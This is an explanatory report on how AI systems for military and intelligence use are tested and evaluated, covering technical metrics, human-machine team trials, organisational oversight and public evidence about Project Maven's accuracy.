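# Evaluating AI for National Security Use: Technical Tests, People and Organisations

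## What these evaluations examine and why model accuracy is not enough

Armed forces, intelligence services and border agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort images, summarise reports, rank options and, in some weapons, pick targets. Before such a system goes into service, somebody has to decide whether particular people may use it for a particular task, and under what limits. Evaluation means gathering and judging the evidence for that decision. Engineers and officials call it TEVV, short for test, evaluation, verification and validation. Verification checks whether a system meets its specification. Validation checks whether it serves its purpose, since a system can meet its specification in full and still not help the people who receive it.

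Suppose a tool flags military vehicles in satellite and drone images, and analysts use the flags to recommend action to a commander. In this invented example, the tool sorts 1,000 images and gets 950 right, an accuracy of 95 per cent. On a quiet day the analysts have time to open every image and catch 40 of the 50 mistakes, so ten go into their recommendations. In a crisis the same analysts give each image a few seconds and catch five, so 45 go through. The model's accuracy is 95 per cent on both days, but the commander receives four and a half times as many mistakes in the crisis. These figures exclude cases in which an analyst overrules the tool when it is right.

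The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted 378 AI use cases in the Department of Defense as of February 2026 in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A use case is a specific scenario in which somebody uses AI, so the figure doesn't count users or decisions. It also depends on what the department's branches chose to report. GAO's earlier *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) counted 571 use cases in 2023 and 1,110 in 2024 across 11 federal agencies with AI inventories.

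### Kinds of use

Sorting intelligence is the oldest of the well-known military uses. Maven, a Pentagon project that began in 2017, detects and identifies objects in imagery and video and points analysts to unusual activity in near real time. Its errors usually do harm only indirectly, because a person reviews what it flags before anyone acts. An analyst who opens a wrongly flagged image will usually notice the mistake, but a missed vehicle is much harder to discover because nobody has a reason to go back to an image that the tool passed over. Facial recognition at airports, which HSToday lists among federal uses in *GAO: Agencies Must Strengthen AI Procurement Practices*, has the same problem, since travellers whom officers stop by mistake will protest but those they wave through by mistake will not.

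Decision-support systems present a commander with options, sometimes ranked. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, in which AI agents (programs that pursue a goal over many steps, using other software as they go) are to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and offer commanders options. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) opens with this example. Errors in the options or their ranking may never be discovered, because the commander picks one plan and nobody finds out how the others would have gone.

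Recommending targets is a form of decision support in which errors can kill and time is often very short. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used the Maven Smart System to do with 20 people the targeting work that had taken 2,000 in 2003. That is a large gain in speed and staffing, but the comparison doesn't show how many recommendations were right, or how many of the other 1,980 people used to catch others' mistakes. Whether an error is discovered after a strike depends on whether anyone investigates and what evidence remains. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out that the Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons does not cover tools that only recommend. Policymakers have presumed that such tools leave human judgment intact, but Rosen and Anderson-Samways think this is flawed because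 a person under time pressure can hardly verify what the system recommends.

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) reproduces a definition of an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. People may have only seconds to correct such a system's error, or no time at all. Even if they discover the error quickly, it may be too late to undo it.

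AI is also used for office work such as drafting, summarising and searching regulations. Each mistake does little harm, and the reader usually has time to check. But the same model can also be used for more serious work. A language model that leaves a caveat out of a travel policy wastes someone's afternoon, but it can leave a similar caveat out of a summary of a source's reliability, and that summary may end up in an intelligence assessment. Evaluations therefore need to focus on the task, since one piece of software can be used for several.

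### Three kinds of evidence

Technical tests evaluate the model or software by itself. They measure how accurate it is, how well it handles unusual inputs, and how easily an adversary can fool it. They come first because they cost less than assembling trained people. If the vehicle tool misses half the vehicles in the test images, there is no point in taking analysts off their shift to try it.

These tests are incomplete even as checks on the model itself. Testers can't try every image the tool might receive, with every angle, season, camouflage pattern and sensor fault. According to the Pentagon guidebook, comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components because their outputs are unpredictable and can change with small changes in input, the models are complex and opaque, and their behaviour depends on the training data. Developers also change the system quickly. All this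 makes it risky to generalise from particular tests. Some testing methods are also immature, which is partly why NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing*, an outline from the US standards institute, puts specific TEVV methods in an appendix.

Human factors evidence covers what people notice and understand, when they rely on the system, and how tired they are. Singh (2025) modelled the detection of improvised explosive devices, holding the AI's technical performance constant and changing only how the human fitted into the process. Some arrangements changed the results a great deal. In one of them, a threshold in the process fell after each correct AI decision, as trust built up, and rose by 20 per cent after an encounter with a device. This rule for trust was the modeller's assumption, so the size of the effect with real soldiers can't be inferred from the finding. But the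 study shows how two systems with identical technical scores can perform differently in use, which testing the detector alone would not reveal.

The *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) from the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) argues for using surveys, which can look less rigorous than an accuracy score. It says that hardware and software alone cannot accomplish missions, and that surveys are often the only way to evaluate workload, fatigue and frustration. Because a badly worded survey will produce bad data, the office asks for scientific survey design.

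Organisational evidence concerns the institution around the users, including its staffing, authority, incentives, procedures and oversight. For its October 2026 audit, GAO surveyed ten officials, each involved with a different AI project. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that three of them did not know whether their project would have continuous monitoring after deployment. Some of the projects were at an early stage, so their monitoring plans may not have been written yet. But suppose the vehicle tool passes its tests on summer images, and its accuracy drops when its unit moves somewhere with snow. If nobody is responsible for watching for that drop, the analysts will go on trusting a test result that is still correct for summer images but no longer describes how the tool performs.

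A *sociotechnical* system is one whose results depend on people and organisations as well as machines, and on how they affect one another. *Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations* (2026) treats any AI in operational use as such a system, and notes that many evaluations still concentrate on the computational part. At a 2024 workshop, whose proceedings are in the National Academies' *Evaluation, Testing, and Oversight* (2025), Laura Weidinger of Google DeepMind described a review of current practice which also found that evaluations mostly examine the technical artefact in isolation. Hanna Wallach of Microsoft Research added that evaluators usually measure what is easy to measure rather than what matters most. That seems to explain why accuracy gets so much attention, since it is a single number that a computer can produce overnight.

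A more accurate model reduces the problem. If it makes five mistakes in the invented example instead of 50, fewer can slip past the analysts. For a low-stakes task, that may be enough. It is less likely to be enough where the remaining mistakes fall on the rare cases that matter most, or where people check less because the tool is usually right. Finding out whether they do check less requires tests with people.

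Richard and colleagues distinguish the model from the agent, which is the model with its memory, tools and control software, and from the deployed system, which also includes the operators and their organisation. Some behaviour appears only when the parts are combined, so evidence about one part may not hold for the whole system. Deploying a system also changes who decides what and who knows what, even if the technology stays the same.

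### Who does what

In the United States, a developer, often a company, builds the vehicle tool and tests it first. A government programme manager runs the project and must ensure that testers have access to the data and the model. This requires some expertise within the government, but officials at several federal agencies told GAO that they had trouble finding technical experts to judge contractors' proposals, HSToday reports.

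GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) describes two main stages of testing. Contractors and the government carry out developmental testing, which gives feedback on the design before initial production or deployment. The government carries out operational testing, which evaluates whether the system is effective and suitable in realistic conditions, before full-rate production or deployment. The statute, as published on GovInfo, refers to field tests under realistic combat conditions and to use "by typical military users". For the vehicle tool, typical users are analysts with ordinary training and an ordinary backlog, so a demonstration by the engineer who built it would not count.

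Operational testers are supposed to be independent. For major programmes, the U.S. Code bars the contractor's employees from taking part in these tests, except to the extent that the Secretary of Defense plans for them to help operate, maintain or support the system in combat. This exception could matter for software that a supplier's engineers will keep running in the field. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) also requires testers to hold back a set of test data that developers never see. DOT&E oversees the testing of major programmes and must approve their operational test plans. According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), its list of programmes under oversight shrank from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, after the Secretary of Defense ordered cuts to the office.

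The using unit supplies the people for the operational test and is affected by the result. Another group, often missing from organisation charts, usually works between the developer and the unit. Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2025) call these people integrators, who link developers with military and political users and need to understand both. In the vehicle example, they would connect the tool to the unit's image feeds and decide where a flag appears on the analyst's screen. Singh's result suggests that such choices can alter performance as much as changing the model would.

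Richard and colleagues distinguish testing and evaluation from the decision to field a system. Testing generates data, and evaluation judges the data against stated criteria. An approving official, normally from outside the test organisation, then decides whether the unit may use the system, weighing the evaluation along with operational need, cost and schedule. The official may therefore approve a tool with mediocre results because the need is urgent. That can be defensible, provided the record shows that the results were mediocre and doesn't present the urgency as a test finding.

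Outside auditors such as GAO check whether officials follow their own rules and have the means to do so. The October 2026 audit, for instance, found the Pentagon's responsible-AI office badly short of staff. The auditors questioned officials but did not test the ten systems themselves. An audit of this kind can show that nobody has arranged to monitor a tool, but not how often the tool mistakes a tractor for a tank.

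### What secrecy changes

Most test data, results and incident reports from these systems never become public, often for good reason. The images in a test set would show an adversary what a satellite can see, and a list of the vehicles that the tool missed would help them hide their own.

Secrecy affects the overseers as well as the public. GAO's June 2026 review of DOT&E left open whether Congress needs explicit requirements to make sure that the office oversees classified programmes, and raised the possibility that the office needs more secure workspace to do so. For everybody else, KJZZ's description of the October audit as "a rare look inside" is about right. The audit covered ten of a reported 378 projects, which is enough to prove that a weakness exists but too few to show how common it is.

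Research outside government has a similar limit. Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 documented testing practices and concluded that the record doesn't support broad claims about how agent systems behave as a whole. Such a review would miss any classified method that does better, as well as any classified failure. The lack of a published incident involving a targeting tool is therefore weak evidence that the tool works, and the lack of a published test is weak evidence that nobody ran one. The announcement of Agent Network included a commitment to "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight". Outsiders can hold the Pentagon to that commitment, but they would need the test reports to judge whether it has kept it.

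The public has access to policy documents, audits, laboratory experiments with volunteers, and investigations of accidents, many of which involved older automation. We can ask three questions of this material. How do evaluators design tests that cover the people and the organisation as well as the model? Once a system is in use, can anyone trace how it affected a particular decision? And what do the findings justify when an official wants to loosen or tighten a limit on a system's use?

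## Defining the use and choosing the technical tests

It is better to start an evaluation from the job than to measure whatever the tool produces and then look for somebody who could use it. The evaluators first write down the mission and the decision the tool will serve, who does which task, the consequences of each kind of error, and the performance the tool has to beat. Only then do they choose technical tests, because until then they can't tell which of the many possible scores matter.

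For the tool that flags vehicles in images, "support analysts with AI" is too vague to test. A more useful description, with invented details, is that an intelligence cell receives 10,000 satellite and drone images a day and searches them for mobile rocket launchers. Every evening its analysts recommend sites to the commander, who decides where to send surveillance drones the next day. A wrong recommendation wastes a flight. If the commander used the same recommendations to decide where to fire, a wrong one might kill people, and the evaluation would have to start again.

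The Department of Defense's Manual 5000.101, which sets the procedures for operational tests of AI, also starts with tasks. Testers must work out in detail what the system is meant to do, how it will do it and what might stop it. They must also count the human as part of the system.

### How many of the flags are right

Suppose 1 per cent of the 10,000 images contain a launcher. According to the developer, the tool flags 90 per cent of the images with a launcher (its recall) and 5 per cent of the images without one (its false-alarm rate). All the numbers for this tool are invented.

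| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launcher in the image | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| No launcher | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

The tool raises 585 flags, of which 90, or about 15 per cent, are right. Engineers call this share the tool's precision. If *p* is the share of images with a launcher, *r* the recall and *f* the false-alarm rate, precision is *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). The result is much lower than the nine in ten that many people would expect from a tool with 90 per cent recall. Images without launchers outnumber the others by 99 to 1, so false alarms on 5 per cent of them outnumber correct flags on 90 per cent of the images with launchers.

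The tool's accuracy, the share of all images it sorts correctly, is still 95 per cent. But a program that never flagged anything would score 99 per cent, so accuracy is close to useless for this job.

Analysts spend most of their time rejecting false flags. At 30 seconds an image, they need almost five hours to check the 585 flagged images, and about four of those hours go on images with no launchers. That may still be worthwhile, since opening all 10,000 images would take 83 hours. The ten missed launchers are a harder problem because they are among 9,415 unflagged images, roughly one in every 940.

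Precision also changes with the mix of images, even when the tool stays the same. If the developer tests on a set in which half the images contain launchers, 95 per cent of the flags will be right at the same recall and false-alarm rate. The developer can report that figure honestly, but only 15 per cent of the unit's flags will be right. If the enemy hides most of its launchers and only ten images a day contain one, the share drops below 2 per cent. Evaluators therefore need an estimate of how common the target will be where the unit works, and a range would be safer than a single number.

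### Who does what

A function allocation lists, for each task, who performs it, who has authority over it and who is responsible for the result. A first draft for the intelligence cell might look like this.

| Task | Performed by | Authority | Responsible for the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag images | Tool | Programme manager, who sets the tool's sensitivity | Programme manager |
| Confirm or reject each flag | Analyst | Analyst | Analyst |
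| Find launchers that the tool missed | Nobody | Programme manager | Analyst |
| Recommend sites | Analyst | Head of the cell | Head of the cell |
| Send a drone | Drone crew | Commander | Commander |

The tool appears only under "performed by" because nobody can hold software accountable. The third row is a problem because the analysts will be blamed for a missed launcher, since finding launchers is their cell's job, but only the programme manager can make the tool more sensitive or pay for more people to search the unflagged images.

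A conscientious analyst in this position will start checking on her own. Suppose she opens one in twenty of the unflagged images. That is 471 images and nearly four hours of work a day, almost as long as the flags take, and she will find an average of one launcher every two days. On about 60 per cent of days she will find nothing. No staffing plan includes these hours. When the cell gets busy she will stop, and the programme manager, who never knew about the checks, won't know that they have ended. If she does them during a trial, the trial will overstate how well the cell will catch misses later.

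Evaluators can close the gap by letting the head of the cell adjust the sensitivity, or by making the programme manager responsible for misses and having that office provide people to check a daily sample of unflagged images. Commanders, too, always answer for things outside their control, but unlike the analyst in this example, they usually have a staff they can give orders to.

The entry "confirm or reject" also needs more detail. Maven grew into a platform that outlines potential targets on a map, and people then review the output and authorise a response, according to the newsletter article *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Katrina Manson's book on Maven, repeats one officer's account of agreeing with the algorithm in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." The same entry could describe both that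 officer and a unit that compares every flag with a second image, so the function allocation has to specify what the person looks at and roughly how long the check should take.

### What each error costs

In the drone example, the analyst loses 30 seconds if she rejects a false flag, and a flight is wasted if she accepts it. A missed launcher may go on to fire. These consequences should determine how sensitive the tool is, since most such tools have an adjustable threshold.

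Suppose a stricter setting cuts the false-alarm rate to 1 per cent and recall to 70 per cent. The tool now raises 169 flags, 70 of them right, and the analysts finish in under an hour and a half. This saves them three and a half hours, but the tool misses 20 more launchers. Finding 70 may be enough if the commander has only five drones to send, but if the cell has to warn a town about rocket fire, the time saved doesn't justify the extra misses. Accuracy rises to almost 99 per cent under the stricter setting in both cases, so it doesn't help the cell choose between the settings.

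How much risk is acceptable also depends on where a system will be used. In Bateman and Manson (2026), *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, Manson says people in the field expect the military to accept more risk from targeting algorithms at sea than on land, and certainly more than in a city. She had heard the argument that civilian ships will have had time to leave a declared war zone, so a detector that can't tell one ship from another may be good enough. That assumes the ships have actually left, and Manson added that the military would have to be careful of its own vessels. But this is the right kind of reasoning, because it starts from what a mistake would hit.

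The Department of Defense's manual requires testers to evaluate the consequences of potential errors once the model is part of a larger system, but it doesn't give a scale for comparing them. Somebody with authority over the mission has to decide how many wasted flights are acceptable to find one launcher. It helps to put that decision in writing before people see the scores and start arguing for the setting that makes the tool look best.

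### Choosing the baseline

A baseline is the performance the tool has to beat, usually that of the same people working without it. The choice of baseline can reverse the conclusion. Suppose the cell has ten hours of analyst time a day, enough to open 1,200 images, and analysts recognise every launcher in an image they open. With the tool, they find 90 launchers and have five hours left over. If they would otherwise pick images at random, they would find 12, so the tool is a huge improvement. If they know the area and choose images five times as likely as average to contain a launcher, they would find 60 without the tool, so the gain is smaller. If another unit lends them enough people to open every image, they would find all 100, and relying on the tool's flags alone would miss ten.

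The fairest baseline is the unit's current performance, with its actual staff and deadlines. Evaluators should measure it, since people tend to overestimate it. Manson recalled that in the years before Maven, five people might watch drone footage all day and still miss a lot. Kraus recounts a live raid in which an algorithm spotted somebody hiding in bushes whom all the human screeners had missed.

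*Sensing the Threat* (2026), by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a US policy group, argues that computer vision is mature, that US intelligence and defence organisations still rely mostly on people to go through imagery, and that this gap has become a strategic weakness. If SCSP is right, analysts may miss things while a slow evaluation runs, which is a good reason to measure the baseline early. But the general maturity of computer vision doesn't show that a particular model will work in a particular place. A detector trained on deserts may fail in a forest.

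### Which technical tests

Writing down the use makes the list of tests much shorter. The intelligence cell needs to know the tool's recall and false-alarm rate on images like its own, broken down by terrain, season and sensor. A score on a public set of everyday photographs is of little use to it. The cell also needs to know whether decoys fool the tool, and whether the version on the unit's computers performs as well as the one in the laboratory, since engineers often compress a model to fit smaller machines.

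The first choice of measures may turn out wrong. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) recommends revising measures as testing goes on, because technical measures may not track how well a system performs in operations. For instance, the cell might discover that recall per site matters more than recall per image, because analysts need to see a launcher only once even if it appears in six images.

The Department of Defense's manual, issued in December 2024, distinguishes four sets of data. Developers train the model on the first and tune it with the second, called the validation set. They share the third, the test set, with the government's testers so that both sides evaluate the model in the same way. The test set may come from the same population of images as the training data, so a good score mainly shows that the model has learned that population.

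The fourth set is the independent one, which testers withhold from developers because developers who can see the images tend to adjust the model until it does well on them, even without meaning to cheat. It must share no images with the other sets, be representative of operations, allow for faulty inputs, and include both familiar and unfamiliar examples. Testers should also add new images over time, partly because each reuse gives developers some information through the score alone.

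A withheld data set can still be too small. If the independent set contains 100 launcher images but only ten show snow, and the tool finds nine of those ten, its measured recall in snow is 90 per cent. With so few images, however, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 60 to 98 per cent. A commander deploying to the Arctic would want to know how uncertain the estimate is.

The manual therefore requires testers to define criteria for whether the test data are adequate. Its two examples are how similar the test data are to the training data and how closely they match the environment in which the unit will operate. The manual sets no minimum score for either, so a programme could comply with a weak criterion, and reviewers should read the criterion itself. For the vehicle tool, a simple version would compare the test set with a month of the unit's own imagery, checking the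 shares of snow, night-time images, camouflaged vehicles and each type of sensor.

Test plans must also include data cards and model cards. A data card records where a dataset came from, how people collected and labelled it, and what it is for. A model card records the model's intended use, the evaluation procedure and the results under various conditions. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses imagery for the US government, has a standard model card. MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says* reports that the agency had accredited two models under formal criteria, one of them from its Maven programme. A card is most useful to a unit whose conditions differ from those of the test, provided someone in the unit reads it. If the vehicle tool's card has no results for snow, the head of the cell knows to ask for them.

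Plans also need a strategy for evaluating the human-machine team. Testers have to find out whether users can predict what the system will do and whether they recognise and react to unexpected behaviour, including when the system is outside the conditions it can handle. Testing this, and measuring workload and trust, requires human participants. The plan must also show how the system aligns with the department's five ethical principles for AI: responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Traceable" can mean several things, from documented methods to a full record of one decision.

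### What the manual leaves out

The manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, as image detectors usually do. It excludes generative AI, reinforcement learning (in which a model learns by trial and error towards a goal) and other advanced types. The department plans to add these when test procedures mature.

This was a defensible place to start, but it now leaves a large gap. War on the Rocks, a defence website, reports that US Central Command used Claude, Anthropic's language model, through the Maven platform to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 campaign against Iran. According to Manson, the language models sped up the surrounding processes and didn't find targets in images themselves. A tester who follows the manual would have detailed procedures for the detectors in such a platform but none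 for the language model, even though the manual also calls for considering the combined results of all the models in a system. The law on operational testing of major programmes still applies to the whole system.

The department had not revised or replaced the manual as of summer 2026. Its official list, *DoW Manuals & Publications*, published under its newer name, the Department of War, has entries up to 10 July 2026 and still shows the manual's original date with no change number.

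The Department of Defense's guidebook on developmental testing came out two months after the manual. Developmental tests come before the operational tests that the manual governs. According to slides from CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre, manuals set out what test programmes must do, while guidebooks give practitioners detailed material on how to do it.

The guidebook therefore puts more weight on involving testers early. Part of their job is to make sure that requirements are testable, for example by replacing "The tool shall help analysts find launchers quickly" with "With the tool, two analysts shall find at least 80 of 100 launchers within five hours", which already includes a mission and a standard. Testers should also share their results with the people writing the concept of employment, which describes how a unit will use the system, so in practice the steps form a loop.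 If early tests show that 85 per cent of flags are false, the unit may keep the tool for the evening search rather than use it for urgent alerts.

The guidebook has a slightly different scope. It leaves out AI that only follows rules written by people, on the ground that ordinary software testing covers it. It discusses reinforcement learning briefly, with more promised, and leaves the emerging issues of testing generative AI to later releases. So neither document gives a tester full procedures for a language model. The *Policies and Guides Change Log* kept by DAU, the Pentagon's acquisition university, dates the guidebook to 27 February 2025 and records no new edition up to 8 April 2026. The log is incomplete, since it has no entry for the Department of Defense's *DTE of AS Guidebook* (September 2025), a companion on autonomous systems.

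### Maven's 60 per cent

The best-known public comparison between a military AI system and human analysts comes from the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. War on the Rocks reports that, as of 2024, Maven identified objects correctly 60 per cent of the time, against 84 per cent for human analysts in the same evaluations. The figures come from an early 2024 Bloomberg report by Manson, not from a published Army test report. In Tech Policy Press' *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, Manson recalls visiting the corps beforehand and seeing an unclassified demonstration of the system.

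Later accounts differ on what the corps measured. The newsletter article refers to "objects", while *NYT*, a Kyiv Independent article on Maven in Ukraine that also credits Bloomberg, refers to soldiers and software identifying a tank. *NYT* adds that Maven's figure fell to 30 per cent in snow. That fits the newsletter's remark that the training data emphasised deserts, and Manson's recollection that in early 2022 the algorithms weren't adapted to Ukraine, snow or tanks. The drop in snow is perhaps the more useful finding, because it gives a commander a reason to restrict the tool in some places and not others.

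The headline comparison is much harder to use. Without a false-alarm rate, nobody can work out how many of Maven's detections were right. The figures of 60 and 84 also don't show whether Maven helped, because they compare software alone with people alone, and the corps had to decide whether people would do better with the software. If the tool's recall in the launcher example were 60 per cent instead of 90, it would be worse than a person at judging a single image, but it would still bring the analysts 60 launchers a day, five times as many as they would find by opening images at random.

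Older figures for Maven show how easily scores from different tests get mixed up. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* relays a report that, a week into combat trials in the Middle East in 2017, an algorithm identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 per cent accuracy. Kraus, drawing on Manson's book, writes that Maven's detections in its early use in Somalia were wrong more than half the time. Both could be true, because conditions differed and because a tool can be accurate overall even when most of its detections are wrong. The invented tool, for example, is 95 per cent accurate, yet 85 per cent of its flags are wrong. Similarly, the figures of 80 per cent in 2017 and 60 per cent in 2024 do not show that Maven got worse.

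The 60 per cent figure from the 2024 comparison is unlikely to describe the system now, after two more years of data and better models. Manson describes Maven's team gathering new satellite images and retraining algorithms overnight during the first months of the war in Ukraine. There is little later public evidence. In August 2024 the corps's deputy commander, Brigadier General John Cogbill, gave the Maven Smart System a "C", according to AFCEA, a defence technology association, but that grade was for the platform and can't be converted into an error rate. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* describes the agency's Maven models as telling objects from non-objects "with high accuracy". The agency's accreditation of a Maven model in 2025 is better evidence because it involved formal criteria, but outsiders can't learn from it how often the model is right.

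In 2026 War on the Rocks still called the 60 and 84 per cent figures the most recent public test data, and judged that nobody outside the programme could say whether the gap had closed, widened or reversed. It also reported that the department relies on vendors' benchmarks and cannot measure the gap independently. If so, secrecy may not be the only reason there is no newer public figure.

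## Testing people and the AI system together

To find out how well analysts do with a tool, testers have to watch them use it, because a more accurate detector doesn't always produce a better team. Suppose one detector gets 95 of 100 images right and another gets 90. If analysts catch one of the first detector's five mistakes and seven of the second's ten, they miss four mistakes with the more accurate detector and three with the other. These counts are invented, but *Human-centred Test and Evaluation of Military AI* (Helmer, Boardman and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point with systems that are 95 and 90 per cent reliable, and calls measuring this trade-off an open problem. It adds that many military systems rely on a person to fix the machine's errors, and that testers generally don't check effectively whether people do so. Testers also often don't check whether people overrule the machine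 when it is right.

### Building the trial

Testers first have to decide who takes part. Units like to send their best people to a trial, and suppliers like to have them, so the results are better than an ordinary shift would achieve. Testers for the launcher cell can avoid this by picking analysts at random from the duty roster and giving them only the training that everyone else will get.

In DASH 3, an Air Force experiment near Las Vegas, six industry teams and a team from a training squadron worked alongside operators from allied forces on AI tools for battle management, according to ExecutiveGov's *US, Allies Test AI-Enabled Human-Machine Teaming in Coalition Battle Management Sprint*. Involving real operators is a good start, but when developers are in the room, a confused operator can ask them what the tool is doing, which won't be possible on a night shift overseas.

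Testers need results for analysts working alone, the tool working alone, and analysts working with the tool. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"*, write the test as two inequalities. The team is worth keeping only if the averages of *T* − *H* and *T* − *A* both exceed the margin the organisation has set, where *T* is the team's score on a task, *H* is the human's score alone and *A* is the AI's score alone.

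Many trials don't test the AI alone, though including that condition can change the conclusion. Khosravi and Huo reanalysed data from six clinical settings and found that in all six, clinicians with AI help did better than clinicians alone but worse than the model alone. If the comparison had been only between clinicians with and without the tool, all six results would have looked like successes. The clinical result doesn't always hold, since on a coding benchmark designed for collaboration, a human-AI team outperformed both the human alone and the AI alone. Policy may forbid a unit to act on a tool's output without human review, but the AI-only score is still useful for checking whether the review makes the output better or worse.

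An analyst who has already seen an image may remember it, so testers should show each image to different analysts in each condition. They should assign both images and analysts at random. Otherwise the keenest analysts may end up with the tool, and testers won't be able to separate the tool's effect from that of the analysts' keenness.

The testers then plant known errors among correct outputs. They should choose mistakes that the tool made on images its developers never saw, such as flagging a lorry loaded with pipes, because invented mistakes tend to be too obvious. The participants should know that the tool makes mistakes, as they would in service, but not which outputs are wrong.

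The proportion of errors in a test matters because people adjust to it. If a tool is wrong once in 20 outputs, an analyst has to judge 400 outputs to see 20 errors, which takes more than three hours at 30 seconds each. Planting more errors would save time, but it would also make analysts warier than they would be in service. With the launcher tool, correct outputs are the rare ones, since only 15 per cent of its flags are right. An analyst has to judge about 130 flags to see 20 correct ones, which takes just over an hour.

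A trial should match the time pressure of the job. The cell's analysts have about 30 seconds per flag, an evening deadline and interruptions, so a trial in a quiet room with no time limit would not measure how they perform at work. Running both a quiet session and a busy one is useful because the difference in results indicates how much protection the commander loses in a crisis.

The trial also needs new and experienced users. New users haven't yet learned where the tool fails. After two months they may have learned this, or they may have stopped checking for errors because the tool has been reliable on the images they usually see. If testers include only new users, the results may be out of date within weeks of fielding.

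Finally, some analysts should have a shift or two to use the tool as they like. Helmer and colleagues observe that operators consistently surprise designers by how they use a system, or by not using it. One analyst might sort the flags by the tool's confidence and open only the top hundred. Another might paste flags straight into the evening's recommendations and check them only if somebody asks. Neither habit appears in the function allocation, and a scripted trial would never reveal them. Testers should hold these sessions early enough to build the habits they discover into the script, and with analysts who won't take part in the scored sessions.

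### Understanding, trust and workload

Scores from such a trial show whether the team works, but testers have to study the people to find out why. In May 2024, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office published a set of testing frameworks that covers models, system integration, operational testing and human systems integration, which means fitting a system to the people who will use it (CDAO, 2024). Testers can group what they need to learn about users into observing (awareness of the system's limits), deciding (mental models and trust) and acting (reliance and workload).

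A *mental model* is a user's idea of how a system works and what it will do next. Suppose the launcher tool has learned to rely on tyre tracks as much as on the launchers themselves. An analyst who thinks the tool recognises the vehicle's shape will trust it when a launcher is parked on tarmac, where there are no tracks and the tool tends to fail. Testers can show her new images and ask her to predict the tool's output before they reveal it. They should compare her score with the score from always predicting "no flag", since that guess is right most of the time.

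*Awareness of the system's limits* means noticing when a limit applies. An analyst may know that the tool performs poorly in snow but not notice that this evening's images come from a valley where it snowed overnight. Testers can switch to such images without telling her and count how many she reviews before she slows down, checks a second source or reports a problem.

Testers can use the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) to measure how well people understand a situation while working with an AI system. They freeze a simulation at moments the participants can't predict, blank the screens and ask what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. They then compare the answers with what was actually happening. SAGAT measures awareness of the whole situation, so testers have to include some questions about the AI system itself, such as which sensor supplied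 the last ten images. The pauses give participants a rest, so testers shouldn't measure speed in the same session.

*Trust* is an attitude and *reliance* is behaviour. An analyst who distrusts the tool may still accept every flag because she has no time to check, and a colleague who trusts it may check everything because his supervisor insists. The Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST) is a questionnaire in which users rate their agreement with nine statements. It measures how well they think they understand a system and how well they think it performs. A high score is desirable only if the system is good enough to justify it. Richard and colleagues argue that operators' reliance on AI agents can only be calibrated against a defined baseline of performance. Evaluators cannot judge whether analysts trust the tool too much in snow unless they know how often it is right in those conditions.

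*Workload* is the effort a task requires of the person doing it. On the usual questionnaire, NASA's Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), people rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance. Testers should report these six ratings as well as the overall score. The launcher tool halves the analysts' hours, for example, but most of the remaining work is rejecting false flags. Time pressure might therefore fall while frustration rises, leaving the overall score almost unchanged. A very low score can also indicate a problem, because people with little to do often stop paying attention.

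Testers need to survey and interview users as well as observe them, because behaviour alone doesn't reveal its cause. Suppose the tool wrongly flags a lorry as a launcher, and an analyst accepts the flag after four seconds. She may trust the tool too much. She may have looked at the image and made the same mistake she would have made without the tool. She may have had 60 flags waiting. Or the screen may require a written reason for rejecting a flag but not for accepting one. The log looks the same in all these cases, but the remedy could be training, sharper images, more staff or a change to the screen.

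Surveys let testers compare many people's answers to the same questions, and interviews can reveal things the testers didn't think to ask about, such as the rejection form. In both, people misremember and like to appear careful. If an analyst says she checks every flag but the log shows she spends four seconds on each, the testers have a discrepancy to investigate. Helmer and colleagues also mention eye tracking, which could show whether she looked at the lorry at all.

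### Counting wrong acceptances and wrong rejections

Suppose the testers now run a trial for the launcher cell. The numbers are again invented. Ten analysts use the tool, and each judges 20 false flags and 20 correct ones, mixed together. A control group of ten other analysts judges the images that produced the false flags, without seeing the tool's output.

| | With the tool | Without the tool |
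|---|---|---|
| Called a launcher where there was none | 60 of 200 (30%) | 24 of 200 (12%) |
| Rejected a correct flag | 20 of 200 (10%) | Not tested |

The analysts accepted 60 of the 200 false flags, but this 30 per cent rate overstates their over-reliance on the tool. The control group made the same mistake on the same images 24 times without seeing any flags, because some lorries look like launchers. The advice therefore added 18 percentage points, or 36 of the 60 mistakes. Identifying which 36 would require other evidence, because these totals do not show whether the tool changed a particular decision.

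The analysts rejected 20 of the 200 correct flags, so under-reliance is 10 per cent. Evaluators also need a control group to interpret this figure. If analysts without the tool overlooked the launcher in 30 of those 200 images, the tool's advice helped on balance, even though people sometimes ignored it.

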